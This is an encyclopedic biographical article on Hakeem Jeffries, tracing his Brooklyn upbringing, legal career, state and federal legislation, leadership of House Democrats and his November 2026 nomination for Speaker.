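# Hakeem Jeffries: from Brooklyn lawyer to House Democratic leader and nominee for Speaker

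## Who is Hakeem Jeffries, and what did he do before Congress?

Hakeem Jeffries (born August 4, 1970) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician from Brooklyn, New York. He has represented New York's 8th district in the US House of Representatives since January 2013 and has led the House Democrats since January 2023. His party won a large House majority in November 2026 and on November 18 nominated him for Speaker by 251 votes to 11 (Green, 2026, *Democrats nominate Jeffries to be House speaker, a historic first*). The full House votes on January 3, 2027 (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*). If Jeffries wins, he will be the first Black Speaker.

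The House Democratic Caucus consists of all the Democratic members of the House. It elects its own leaders and chooses the party's candidate for Speaker. Jeffries chaired the caucus from 2019 to 2023, running its meetings. Since 2023 he has been minority leader, the head of the smaller of the two parties in the House. A minority leader can rally votes and bargain with the majority but does not set the House's agenda. The Speaker, who presides over the House, largely decides which bills reach a vote. The whole House elects the Speaker, and Jeffries will need 218 votes. Until he is elected, he is Speaker-designate, the majority party's nominee, and has none of the office's powers.

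### Education

Jeffries grew up in Crown Heights, in central Brooklyn, and graduated from Midwood High School in 1988. According to Binghamton University, a state university in upstate New York, he earned a bachelor's degree in political science there in 1992. *Jeffries is in the House* (2013), an alumni profile that his congressional office republished, lists a second field, Afro-American and African studies. Jeffries had considered studying law and philosophy but changed his mind after attending a philosophy class. A course by the political scientist David Cingranelli interested him more. It covered statecraft, the ways a government can influence other countries without using military force. Jeffries recalled applying the lesson to the affairs of the Black Student Union.

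In February 1992 the union invited Leonard Jeffries, a Black studies professor at City College of New York who had accused "rich Jews" of financing the slave trade. Jewish students demanded that the university cancel the talk. Hakeem Jeffries, the professor's nephew and the union's political representative, defended the invitation in public while trying to calm the campus, and the speech went ahead peacefully, according to The New York Times article *How Big Law and Black Brooklyn Fueled Hakeem Jeffries's Rise* (2023). Jeffries says he does not share his uncle's views. The newspaper also found that he had at times played down how much he knew of the controversy, which is hard to reconcile with his role in it.

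That spring a jury acquitted four white police officers over the beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist, and Jeffries watched the unrest in Los Angeles on television. Russell-Kraft's NYU Law profile, *Deep Roots*, dates Jeffries's decision to become a lawyer to that moment, though his high school yearbook had already listed law as his ambition. By then he had accepted a place at Georgetown University in Washington, so he first earned a master's degree in public policy there in 1994.

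Jeffries earned his law degree from New York University in 1997. NYU Law's *Hakeem Jeffries '97 elected to lead House Democrats* (2022) records that he graduated magna cum laude and served on the student-edited law review. In his last year he took the school's juvenile rights clinic, and he has credited that work with shaping the criminal justice bills he later wrote. He gave the student address at convocation, where the dean, John Sexton, said it would be no surprise if Jeffries ended up in Congress.

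### Legal career

Jeffries considered becoming a civil rights prosecutor at the Justice Department, Russell-Kraft writes, but did not want to leave New York again. He spent 1997 and 1998 as a law clerk to Harold Baer Jr., a federal trial judge in Manhattan, and then worked until 2004 as a litigation associate at Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large corporate law firm. A KRDO career timeline lists 1997 as the start of the Paul, Weiss job, but 1998 is more likely because the clerkship ran into that year.

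Jeffries practiced civil litigation, mostly for companies, and some of his work concerned intellectual property. At Paul, Weiss, he helped settle a dispute over the album *The Miseducation of Lauryn Hill*, The New York Times reported. He drew on his intellectual property experience years later when he worked on copyright laws in Congress. He also gained a political ally at the firm, Theodore V. Wells Jr., a nationally known defense lawyer with wide connections.

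In early 2004 Jeffries moved to the media company Viacom as an in-house litigator, and by 2006 he was assistant general counsel at CBS. His best-known case from those years arose from the February 2004 Super Bowl, which CBS broadcast. During the halftime show Justin Timberlake briefly exposed Janet Jackson's breast, and Jeffries worked on the company's defense against the resulting indecency fines. CBS got the fines thrown out on appeal in 2011, when Jeffries had been a state legislator for more than four years.

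### Three campaigns for one seat

In 2000, while still at Paul, Weiss, Jeffries ran for the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. He sought the 57th district seat, which Roger Green had held since 1981. The district covered Fort Greene, Clinton Hill, Prospect Heights and neighboring parts of Brooklyn, and was so heavily Democratic that the party primary effectively decided the election. Jeffries lost the primary to Green by 18 percentage points.

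The state then redrew its districts, leaving Jeffries's home outside the 57th. "I went to bed in the 57th and woke up somewhere else," he said later, in Gotham Gazette's *Succeeding Green in Fort Greene*. He ran again in 2002 and lost by more. Brooklyn Paper's *Big win sends Hakeem to Assembly* says Jeffries came so close to winning that Green and his allies in Albany, the state capital, moved the boundary to get rid of him. But Jeffries had lost by 18 points, and the article seems to have confused the two races. The boundary did change, but the motive is harder to establish.

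A third opening came in June 2004, when Green resigned after pleading guilty to petty larceny. He had billed the state for trips that a state contractor had given him free. He then ran for the same seat with the Brooklyn party organization's support. Jeffries did not run, and neither did the other prominent people local columnists had suggested as candidates, according to Gotham Gazette's *State Assembly District 57*. Green had no opponent in the primary.

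Two years later Green gave up the seat to run for Congress. Three Democrats competed to succeed him: Jeffries, the activist Bill Batson, who had worked for the state senator David Paterson, and Freddie Hamilton, who ran a child and family services organization. The main issue in the campaign was Atlantic Yards, a $4.2 billion plan by the developer Forest City Ratner for 16 high-rise buildings and a basketball arena. Hamilton backed it and Batson opposed it outright. Jeffries would not denounce the project but called it too dense for the surrounding streets, and he objected to the use of eminent domain, the power to take private property for a public purpose. He also wanted to repeal the Urstadt law, which gives the state legislature, rather than the city, control over New York City's rents.

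Jeffries had more money and more support from the party establishment than his rivals. Our Time Press, in *Open Field in the 57th Assembly District*, put his fundraising at $90,000, against $62,000 for Batson and $17,000 for Hamilton. The local paper's writer found his policies much like Green's and was "not totally convinced of his passion." Jeffries won the September primary with 64 percent of the vote, to Batson's 24 and Hamilton's 11. Batson conceded that Jeffries had outworked him door to door. Brooklyn Paper presented the result as a landslide for a supporter of Atlantic Yards, while Daniel Goldstein, an opponent of the project, counted the combined 88 percent for Jeffries and Batson as a vote against eminent domain. Jeffries had left his position open enough to allow both readings. He won the general election on November 7, 2006, as Gotham Gazette's *2006 Election Results* (2006) shows,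 and took his seat in January 2007.

### In the Assembly, 2007–2012

Jeffries served three two-year terms. By the end of his first term, he had introduced about 40 bills, including measures on affordable housing and tenant protection, according to Gotham Gazette's *Jeffries Seeks a Second Term* (2008), which took the figure from his website. He later co-sponsored the bill that legalized same-sex marriage in the state. He also kept practicing law during these years, in a part-time role at a personal injury firm that The New York Times described as "lucrative".

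The seat was soon safe. In 2010 he won 21,577 votes as a Democrat and another 4,322 for the Working Families Party, since New York lets a candidate run for several parties at once. His Republican opponent got 652, according to the New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2010). The two laws for which his time in Albany is best known also date from that year.

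### The stop-and-frisk database law

Police may stop and question a person on reasonable suspicion, and sometimes frisk them for weapons. The number of such stops in New York City rose from under 100,000 in 2002 to 581,000 in 2009, according to *Governor Paterson Signs Bill Limiting NYPD Storage of Personal Information* (2010) by the Drug Policy Alliance, an advocacy group. About 85 percent of the people stopped faced no charge, and 90 percent were not white.

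Officers nonetheless entered the names and addresses of those they released into an electronic database, and the department kept them indefinitely. The city had set up the database to comply with a 2001 City Council law, as Baker and Moynihan (2010) explained in *Paterson Signs Bill Limiting Stop-and-Frisk Data*. By 2010 detectives were searching it for suspects. An innocent person could therefore turn up in a later investigation only because an officer had once stopped him. This risk fell mostly on young Black and Latino men, who made up most of those stopped.

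Jeffries sponsored the Assembly bill to end this. Eric Adams, a former police captain who later became the city's mayor, sponsored the Senate version. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2010 (JURIST, *New York governor signs law banning 'stop and frisk' database*, 2010), and Paterson, by then governor, signed it on July 16.

The department may keep a stopped person's identity in an electronic database only if officers charge that person with a crime or a lesser violation. Police can still record that a stop took place, so the database survived without the names of people who were not charged, according to NBC New York's *Paterson Signs Law Restricting Stop-and-Frisk Database*. The law did not change officers' power to stop people, and it applied only in New York City, according to American City & County's *New York ends police database of people they frisked*.

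Mayor Michael Bloomberg and his police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, fought the bill until it became law. Newsday reported in *Guv signs law limiting stop-frisk database* that Kelly met Paterson twice to ask for a veto. As an example of the database's use, the paper described the investigation of an anti-gay attack that March. Detectives who knew only the attackers' first names searched the database, found two men whom officers had earlier stopped in the area, and made an arrest. Kelly cited 178 cases, including 17 murders, in which the records had helped identify suspects. Golden (2010), a Republican state senator and former city police officer, complained that the law added to the decay of the state's public safety policy.

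Kelly's list deserves some weight, but less than he gave it. The Colorlines article *NY State Makes Cops Stop Collecting Names at Stop-and-Frisk* cites New York Times reporting that in at least 25 of the cases it was difficult to see how the database had contributed. And a list of cases in which a search helped cannot show how many would have gone unsolved without it. Other critics thought the law did too little. Colorlines pointed out that the stops would continue, and with them the racial profiling. Supporters and critics largely agreed that the law limited what happened to people's names after a stop but did not protect them from being stopped. Jeffries has called the law his proudest legislative achievement.

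### The prison-count law

Jeffries had learned in 2002 how redistricting could affect a candidate, and his second major law concerned the population figures states use to draw districts. The federal census counted prisoners as residents of the place where they were held, and New York used that count for its own districts even though the prisoners could not vote there.

Suppose every district must contain 100,000 people, and one of them includes a prison with 5,000 inmates. Its other 95,000 residents then get the same representation as 100,000 people elsewhere, while the neighborhoods the prisoners came from lose 5,000 people from their count. *Fixing prison-based gerrymandering after the 2010 Census* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2010) notes that counting inmates this way was also at odds with the state's own rules, under which a prison cell is not a residence. Opponents called the practice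 prison-based gerrymandering, after the older term for drawing districts to favor one side. Jeffries was taking up a cause that Batson, his defeated rival, had campaigned on in the 2006 primary.

He joined the state senator Eric Schneiderman and the civil rights leader Al Sharpton in a statewide campaign to change how prisoners were counted before the next round of redistricting, according to the New York State Senate's *Coalition Announces New Statewide Campaign To End Prison-Based Gerrymandering Before 2010 Census*. Jeffries sponsored the Assembly's bill and Schneiderman the Senate's. Legislators passed the measure as part of a revenue bill, according to the Senate's *Senate Passes Bill Ending Prison Gerrymandering In New York* (2010). Paterson signed it on August 11, 2010, making New York the second state to adopt the change.

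Under the law, the state's prison department gives its records to LATFOR, the legislative task force that prepares New York's district maps. The task force looks for each prisoner's last verifiable home address and counts the person there before drawing districts. The Senate's *Prison Based Gerrymandering* specifies that this applies to state legislative and local government districts. It does not apply to congressional districts.

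The main opposition came in court, where Elizabeth Little, a Republican state senator, and other plaintiffs sued LATFOR and the prison department, arguing that the law violated the state constitution. Civil rights groups joined the defense on behalf of 15 rural and urban voters, according to *Little v. LATFOR* by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). In December 2011 Justice Eugene Devine rejected the challenge, which cleared LATFOR to draw the new maps under the law, according to the Brennan Center's *Albany Judge Upholds Law Ending Prison-Based Gerrymandering* (2011). The plaintiffs later dropped the case, the NYCLU announced, and the new counting method stood.

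## How did he rise from new congressman to House Democratic leader?

Jeffries ran for Congress when a seat came open, as he had for the Assembly in 2006. Edolphus Towns, a Brooklyn Democrat with 30 years in the House, retired in 2012. Two Democrats, Jeffries and city councilman Charles Barron, competed to succeed him. WNYC's *Barron and Jeffries in Bitter Battle for Congressional Seat* (2012) described Jeffries as a legislator known for working across political divides. Barron had drawn attacks for praising foreign dictators and criticizing Israel, but his constituents valued his work on everyday local problems.

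Most labor groups and the party establishment backed Jeffries, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hakeem Jeffries Defeats Charles Barron In New York House Race*. Barron had the support of the big public employee unions and, less predictably, Towns, whom he had nearly beaten in a 2006 primary. Commentators expected a close race, but Jeffries won the June 26 primary by 28,271 votes to 11,130, or about 72 percent to 28, according to the New York City Board of Elections. Colvin, Sharp and colleagues (2012), in *Hakeem Jeffries Easily Beats Charles Barron in 8th District*, called the margin far wider than many had expected. Jeffries won the November general election with 90.1 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New York's 8th Congressional District elections, 2012*, and took his seat on January 3, 2013.

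### Making laws from the minority

Republicans controlled the House for Jeffries's first six years, so he could pass very little without their help. His early laws were small. One required the Interior Department to study whether a Revolutionary War monument in Fort Greene belonged in the national park system. Another, signed in April 2015, gave a tax break to people who donated to the families of two police officers killed in his district. He worked on his two best-known laws, both from 2018, with Doug Collins, a Georgia Republican who sat with him on the House Judiciary Committee.

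The first was the Music Modernization Act, which drew on Jeffries's background in intellectual property and changed how streaming services such as Spotify pay songwriters. Until then, a service had to negotiate with each song's owner or obtain a license under federal law one song at a time, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Creation of the Music Modernization Act*. These services offer tens of millions of songs, and the records of who wrote them were often incomplete. A service that could not identify a song's owner could file a notice and play the song without paying royalties.

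Collins and Jeffries proposed a single blanket license to replace this system. A new organization, funded by the streaming services, administers the license and keeps a database of song owners so it can send them royalties. Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, credited both men with the proposal and, in *Statement of Ranking Member Jerrold Nadler for the Committee on the Judiciary*, described it as one part of a larger package. Other parts let performers collect royalties on recordings made before 1972, which federal copyright law had not covered, and helped producers and sound engineers get paid.

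Eight members introduced the combined bill, and the House passed it 415–0 on April 25, 2018, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Approves Judiciary Committee's Bipartisan Music Licensing Legislation* (2018). It became law that October. Jeffries was therefore the leading Democrat on the central proposal but one of several authors of the combined bill. The music and technology industries had largely agreed on the bill before the vote. The second law was much harder to pass, and most of the resistance Jeffries met came from Democrats.

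### The First Step Act

In May 2018, Collins and Jeffries brought a bill to the House on conditions in federal prisons. It offered $50 million a year over five years for education, job training and drug treatment. Prisoners who completed programs would earn credits toward serving the end of their sentences in a halfway house or at home, but the bill did not shorten anyone's sentence. It also banned the shackling of pregnant women and called for placing prisoners within 500 miles of their families.

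That omission split the Democrats. Senators Dick Durbin, Kamala Harris and Cory Booker joined Representatives Sheila Jackson Lee and John Lewis in a letter urging colleagues to vote no. The Hill's *Democrats urge colleagues to oppose prison reform bill* quoted them as calling the bill "a step backwards." They refused to support prison reform unless Congress also changed sentencing law. They considered the funding inadequate, and they did not trust Attorney General Jeff Sessions, an opponent of reform, with the discretion the bill gave him. Other critics worried that the algorithms used to rate each prisoner's risk of reoffending might be racially biased. Above all, according to The Marshall Project's *Is The "First Step Act" Real Reform?* (2018), they feared that Congress would pass the limited bill, congratulate itself and not return to the subject for years.

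Jeffries answered the next day with a seven-page letter. According to The Hill's *Dem lawmaker spars with own party over prison reform*, he said his colleagues' letter was "riddled with factual inaccuracies." In particular, he denied that the bill would keep some prisoners out of the rehabilitation programs. More broadly, he argued that Republicans held the White House and both chambers, and that the Senate's Republican leader did not seem to want a comprehensive bill. He asked how the objectors expected to get one without first taking up the bill that could pass. At a committee hearing he had said that no "legislative magic wand" would end mass incarceration at once.

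He was right about access to the programs under the final law, which requires the Bureau of Prisons to offer them to every prisoner. But people convicted of any of dozens of listed offenses cannot earn the credits that lead to an earlier move out of prison. Civil rights groups had objected to similar exclusions in the House bill, and Jeffries's answer did not resolve that objection.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 360 votes to 59, with 134 Democrats in favor, according to The Hill's *House easily passes prison reform bill backed by Trump*. The bill then stalled. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, insisted that it also include sentencing reform, which the Senate added.

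The Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) sets out the changes:

- For drug traffickers with one qualifying earlier conviction, the mandatory minimum fell from 20 years to 15. For those with two or more, it fell from life to 25 years.
- Judges gained more freedom to go below the minimum for low-level, nonviolent drug offenders.
- Prosecutors could no longer use two gun charges from the same case to trigger a 25-year minimum meant for repeat offenders.
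- People imprisoned under the harsher crack cocaine penalties that Congress had eased in 2010 could ask a court for a shorter sentence.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had both opposed the May bill. They backed the new version in *The ACLU and The Leadership Conference Urge Members of Congress to Support*, calling the sentencing changes "a modest improvement" and asking members to vote yes. The House approved it 358–36 on December 20, according to The Texas Tribune's *Criminal justice overhaul passes U.S. House, heads to Trump for signature* (2018). President Donald Trump signed it the next day. Some accounts wrongly give that count for the May vote.

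Jeffries had said the bill would be a start, and it was. But the objectors were right that Congress could get more. House Republicans and Trump's adviser Jared Kushner had argued that Trump would sign only a bill limited to prisons, and he signed a broader one. Jeffries later worked with some of the objectors. *Reps. Jeffries, Bacon, Nadler, Mace, Jackson Lee Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2021), a statement from his office, announced another sentencing bill, with Jackson Lee and Durbin among its sponsors. That bill did not become law, so the fear that Congress would be slow to return to the subject had some basis.

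The early results look good but are not conclusive. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a research organization, estimated that people released under the act reoffended about 55 percent less often than similar people released before it. The comparison accounted for risk scores and time since release, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that the Justice Department could not yet determine recidivism rates under the act because too little time had passed.

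### The CASE Act

Jeffries was the chief sponsor of a third law, the Copyright Alternative in Small-Claims Enforcement Act (CASE Act), which was meant to help photographers, illustrators, songwriters and others whose work someone had copied without permission. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2019), Jeffries put the average cost of a federal infringement case at about $350,000. He said most lawyers would not take a case worth $30,000 or less, so small creators had "a right without a remedy."

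The bill created a Copyright Claims Board inside the Copyright Office. The board works remotely, lets people appear without a lawyer, and can award up to $15,000 for each work and $30,000 in total. Although Jeffries told the House that both sides had to agree to take part, a person who does not opt out within 60 days of receiving a claim is bound by the result and gives up the right to a jury trial. Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican who managed the bill with Jeffries on the floor, defended the rule, arguing that infringers could ignore claims if defendants had to opt in.

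The House passed the bill 410–6 in October 2019 (Nicholson, 2019, *CASE Act Passes U.S. House Of Representatives*). It became law in December 2020 as part of a large spending package. The board opened in June 2022 and had received more than 1,700 claims by February 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), or fewer than 500 a year. The office considers the board a success but has asked Congress to shorten and simplify the process.

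### The race against Barbara Lee

Jeffries also rose within the party, serving from 2017 to 2019 as one of three co-chairs of the Democratic Policy and Communications Committee, which shapes the House Democrats' public message. He appeared often on television during the 2018 midterm campaign, and colleagues valued his public speaking.

The next post, caucus chair, opened unexpectedly when Joe Crowley of Queens, who held it and was a likely future Speaker, lost his June 2018 primary to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newcomer from the party's left. Barbara Lee of California was already running to replace him as chair when Jeffries entered the race, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries defeats Barbara Lee for Democratic caucus leadership*. Jeffries won 123 to 113 on November 28.

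Policy played little part in the campaign. Jeffries and Lee both belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus and the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Lee had served seven more terms, and the Black Caucus traditionally respects seniority, but some of its members told Roll Call that they chose Jeffries partly because he might one day become the first Black Speaker (*Hakeem Jeffries Wins Democratic Caucus Chair Race Against Barbara Lee*, 2018). The three most senior House Democrats, Nancy Pelosi, Steny Hoyer and James Clyburn, were all in their late seventies. Jeffries, who was 48, campaigned on "generational change," which Lee considered ageist. He also pointed to his work with every wing of the party and with Republicans, citing the criminal justice bill then before the Senate.

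The candidates appealed to different parts of the party. Lee was a hero to many on the left because she had cast the only vote against authorizing military force after the September 11 attacks. Jeffries supported charter schools, relied heavily on money from corporate political action committees and had sided with Wall Street on some votes, according to *Joe Crowley's Parting Shot* (The Intercept, 2018). Less than 2 percent of his campaign money came from small donors.

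The Intercept also reported that Crowley had told members before the vote that Lee had given money to Ocasio-Cortez. Lee did donate, as other senior Democrats did, but not until two weeks after the primary. Jeffries denied that Crowley had worked to win him votes and said party leaders had stayed neutral. Lee believed a majority of the caucus had promised to vote for her, and she would have won if six members had switched their votes. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can tell whether Crowley's story changed the result. A Democratic operative who supported Jeffries doubted that it had.

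### Caucus chair and impeachment manager

The win made Jeffries the fifth-ranking House Democrat just as the party took back the majority. The Washington Times (2018) reported that he promised a "member-driven" caucus. For four years he ran the caucus's regular meetings, which put him in front of all the people who would choose the next leader. Many Democrats already saw the job as a step toward the speakership.

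In January 2020, Trump's impeachment trial also let Jeffries show a national audience how he handled an argument under pressure. The House had impeached Trump for pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival, and for obstructing the inquiry that followed. Pelosi, then Speaker, named Jeffries one of seven House managers, the members who act as prosecutors in the Senate trial. When one of Trump's lawyers asked why they were there, Jeffries went through the charges and ended with a line from the Brooklyn rapper the Notorious B.I.G.: "And if you don't know, now you know." The Senate acquitted Trump in February.

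### Succeeding Pelosi

Pelosi had led the House Democrats since 2003. Republicans narrowly won the House in November 2022, and later that month she announced that she would not seek another term as leader. Hoyer, her deputy, also stepped aside, and Clyburn sought a lower post. These decisions cleared the way for Jeffries, whom all three outranked, and Pelosi endorsed him.

The other likely contenders ran for different posts: Katherine Clark of Massachusetts for whip, the party's chief vote counter, and Pete Aguilar of California for caucus chair. Jeffries could not have stayed on as caucus chair because the caucus limits its chairs to two consecutive terms. The left, which had come within a few votes of beating him in 2018, did not run a candidate. House Democrats chose him unanimously on November 30, 2022, and he took office as minority leader on January 3, 2023, the day the House began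 its long series of ballots for Speaker.

Jeffries was the first Black lawmaker to lead either party in the House or the Senate. Other Black Democrats had held senior posts before him, including William Gray of Pennsylvania, who chaired the caucus in 1989, and Clyburn, who served twice as whip.

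## What has he done as leader, and how did he become the nominee for Speaker?

For four years Jeffries led the Democratic minority against Republican majorities of only a few seats. A Speaker with so small a majority sometimes needs votes from the other party, whose leader can ask for something in return. Jeffries could bargain this way only if Democrats voted together, as they did in his first week as leader.

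### The 15 ballots of January 2023

A candidate for Speaker needs a majority of the votes cast for a named person. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader, could lose only four of his party's 222 members, and about 20 on its right refused to support him. All 212 Democrats voted for Jeffries on every ballot except the twelfth, which one of them missed because of surgery. Jeffries received more votes than McCarthy on the first 11 ballots, but never a majority.

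Jeffries had no real chance of winning, so his members gave up little by staying loyal, but their loyalty made it much harder for McCarthy to win. If a group of Democrats had stayed away or voted "present," McCarthy would have needed fewer votes. Instead he had to win over the Republican holdouts. He won on the fifteenth ballot after making several concessions, including a rule that let any one member force a vote on removing him. Jeffries kept his side together in later contests too. Mesa (2026), in *Jeffries courts progressive Democrats before Wednesday House speaker vote*, counted 20 ballots for Speaker, over two Congresses, in which Jeffries lost no Democratic votes.

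### Votes the Republicans lacked

In the spring of 2023 the government was running out of ways to stay under the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. McCarthy negotiated a deal with President Biden, but many Republicans disliked it. On May 31 the House had to approve the terms of debate before it could take up the bill. The majority party normally wins such procedural votes alone, but this time so many Republicans voted no that the measure needed Democratic votes. Jeffries held up a green card to signal that Democrats could vote yes, and more than 50 did. The bill then passed, and Biden signed it on June 3.

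The same thing happened several times the next year. In March 2024 the House passed a $741 billion spending package with Democratic votes, though most Republicans voted against it. Jeffries had helped secure funding for at least one local project for each Democratic member. In April three Republicans on the committee that sets the terms of debate opposed bringing aid bills for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan to the floor, so the committee's Democrats supplied the votes. The House passed the aid on April 20.

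Jeffries overstated his party's power when he told the television program *60 Minutes* that House Democrats had been "governing as if we were in the majority." He could supply votes and bargain over terms, but Speaker Mike Johnson, McCarthy's successor, decided when the House would vote. The Senate passed its version of the aid in February, and Johnson did not bring the aid to a House vote for more than two months.

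### Removing one Speaker and keeping another

Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, filed a motion to vacate, which is a motion to remove the Speaker, against McCarthy in October 2023 after McCarthy relied on Democrats to pass a spending bill. McCarthy's allies tried to table the motion, which would have killed it without a direct vote, but Democrats and 11 Republicans blocked them. On October 3, eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove McCarthy, the first Speaker the House had ever removed.

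Democrats had helped punish McCarthy for working with them, an awkward result for a leader who advocated bipartisanship. Jeffries gave his reasons that day in his *Dear Colleague on the Pending Republican Motion to Vacate the Chair* (2023). He wrote that Republicans had restructured the House to give extremists power. Semafor reported that he also said Democrats were still willing to find common ground but Republicans were not, and that ending the "House Republican Civil War" was now the Republicans' job.

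After the vote, Jeffries invited "traditional Republicans" to break with their party's right and work with Democrats (Jeffries, 2023, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the Motion to Vacate the Chair*). In a newspaper column, he proposed a bipartisan governing coalition that would prevent a small group from blocking bills most members supported. Republicans did not accept. They spent three weeks finding a replacement and elected Johnson without any Democratic votes.

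Johnson had the same small majority and the same rebels. He and Jeffries cooperated on some matters, including a joint task force on artificial intelligence, and in April 2024 Johnson allowed the votes on foreign aid. On May 8, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who opposed the Ukraine money, forced a vote on a motion to remove him. This time Democratic leaders said they would vote to table it, citing Johnson's decision to allow the aid votes.

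The House tabled the motion to remove Johnson by 359 votes to 43. Republicans voted 196 to 11 for tabling, and Democrats 163 to 32. If all 195 of those Democrats had voted against tabling, it would have failed by 206 to 196, and Johnson would have faced a direct vote on his job. McCarthy had also passed important bills with Democratic votes, so it is hard to find one principle that explains why Democrats saved Johnson but not McCarthy. The two decisions make more sense as bargaining. Johnson had just given Democrats something they badly wanted, at some risk to himself, and they had reason to show that a Speaker who did so could survive.

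### The long speech and the shutdown

Jeffries had less bargaining power in 2025 because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. They could pass their main bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, without any Democratic votes. It extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and cut Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

On July 3 Jeffries used a custom that lets party leaders speak on the House floor without a time limit. He spoke for 8 hours and 44 minutes, 12 minutes longer than McCarthy's 2021 record, and told the stories of people who stood to lose from the bill. Jeffries had said he would take his "sweet time," and he seems to have wanted mainly to draw attention to the cuts. The speech delayed the bill, but the House passed it that afternoon.

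The next fight was about tax credits that lower the price of insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. Congress had temporarily made the credits more generous, and the increase was due to end in December 2025. Democrats refused to support a spending bill unless it extended the increase, and the government shut down for 43 days that fall. Republicans had the votes to pass a spending bill in the House without Democrats, so the Democrats' leverage was in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes.

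Republicans accused Democrats of shutting down the government over a separate policy dispute. Jeffries answered that he had been asking for negotiations since the summer and that Trump had not met with him until September 29, just before the deadline. The shutdown ended in November when several Senate Democrats accepted a deal that did not extend the credits. Jeffries opposed the deal but could not stop it, and many on the left complained that the party had given up too soon.

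### The discharge petition

That month Jeffries filed a discharge petition for a three-year extension of the credits. A discharge petition forces a House vote on a bill against the Speaker's wishes once 218 members sign. Such petitions usually fail because members of the majority rarely defy their own Speaker so openly. Democrats did not have 218 members, so Jeffries needed Republicans. In December four Republicans from competitive districts signed, bringing the total to 218.

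The House passed the extension 230 to 196 on January 8, 2026, with every voting Democrat and 17 Republicans in favor. It was the clearest case of Jeffries setting the House's agenda from the minority. But a discharge petition has no force in the Senate, and the extension never became law. The larger credits had already expired for an estimated 22 million people, according to *Hakeem Jeffries Can Live With "Medicare for More"* (Washington, 2026).

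Democrats now plan to restore the credits in 2027. Beeton (2026) reports in *Elections Have Consequences* that they intend to use budget reconciliation, which lets some tax and spending bills pass the Senate by a simple majority. Senator Tim Kaine, who will chair the Senate Budget Committee, expects a bill in March or April. The bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

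### The redistricting fight

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025, at Trump's urging, Texas Republicans drew a new map meant to win them as many as five more seats. Jeffries pressed Democratic-controlled states to redraw their own maps in response. That November, about 64 percent of California voters chose to replace the map drawn by the state's independent commission with one that favored Democrats.

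A supporter of the California commission said Democrats should try to win Republican seats rather than redraw them. Other critics said the party had given up the moral high ground, and Johnson pointed to Democrats' own long history of drawing maps in their favor. Jeffries replied that Republicans had started an "arms race" and that Democrats could not "unilaterally disarm." He wanted Democratic states to suspend their rules for fair maps until the whole country agreed on common rules.

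The redistricting effort is easy to defend as a tactic, but it is harder to reconcile with the law Jeffries wrote in Albany to make districts fairer, and it does nothing for voters who lose a neutral map. It also had setbacks, including in Virginia, where the state's highest court threw out a map that voters had approved and that could have gained Democrats four seats. The party did not need the extra seats, because its majority in November 2026 was far larger than any gain from the new maps.

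### The nomination

Some Democrats wanted a different Speaker even before the election. In September Nicole Whitted, an author who posts on TikTok, started a petition for a different Speaker that drew more than 1.1 million signatures. By November 16 another 147,000 people had signed a petition urging Ayanna Pressley, a progressive from Massachusetts, to run, Mesa reported. Neither Pressley nor anyone else ran against Jeffries.

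The critics objected to Jeffries's support for Israel and his ties to AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. They were also angry about a private meeting in August with Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and about a proposed rule to penalize members who defied party leaders on procedural votes. Don Leonard, a newly elected Democrat from Ohio, said senior colleagues had threatened to make his life "a living hell" if he opposed Jeffries. Leonard did not name them, so his claim is hard to check.

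Health care was the main policy dispute. Many progressives want Medicare for All, a bill to create a national public insurance program. Jeffries co-sponsored it until he became leader, but in August 2026 he said he did not support it as legislation. He has since backed a smaller plan, "Medicare for More." It would lower the eligibility age for Medicare, the public program for older people, and add dental, vision and hearing care. It would also cover all children. Washington pointed out that the plan would change nothing for people aged 26 to 55. Jim Kessler of Third Way, a centrist think tank, told Mesa that these were commitments "moderate Democrats can swallow."

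Jeffries's allies had hoped the caucus would nominate him by acclamation, but on November 17 he asked for a counted secret ballot, a change that Solender described as calling his critics' bluff. The caucus voted the next day. He won 251 to 11, and two people did not vote.

Eight of the 11 opponents have identified themselves, all of them newly elected. Six signed a joint statement: Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier of New York, Chris Rabb of Pennsylvania, Donavan McKinney of Michigan, Melat Kiros of Colorado and Adam Hamawy of New Jersey. *There'll be no hostage-taking* (Solender, 2026) reports that Leonard and Angela Gonzales-Torres of California said separately that they had voted no. Frederick Haynes of Texas also signed the statement, and some lists count him among the 11, but *The Democrats Who Voted Against Nominating Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker* (Lee, 2026) explains that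 he was ill and missed the vote.

The signers had four demands:

- pass Medicare for All
- stop what they called "ICE terror," meaning the conduct of the federal immigration enforcement agency
- get money out of politics
- end what they called "the genocide in Gaza"

They acknowledged "meaningful progress" in their talks with Jeffries and said the talks were continuing. He answered that Democrats' job was to fight "MAGA extremism, not each other," according to the Associated Press' *Hakeem Jeffries could become the first Black House speaker after Democratic nomination* (2026). He also called the status quo unacceptable and promised "transformational change," but did not accept the signers' four demands as stated.

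Most prominent progressives supported him, including Pressley, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pramila Jayapal, the lead House sponsor of Medicare for All. Jayapal said she felt good about his commitments on health care and immigration. The opposition was much smaller than the petitions had suggested, although many who voted for him will keep pressing the same demands.

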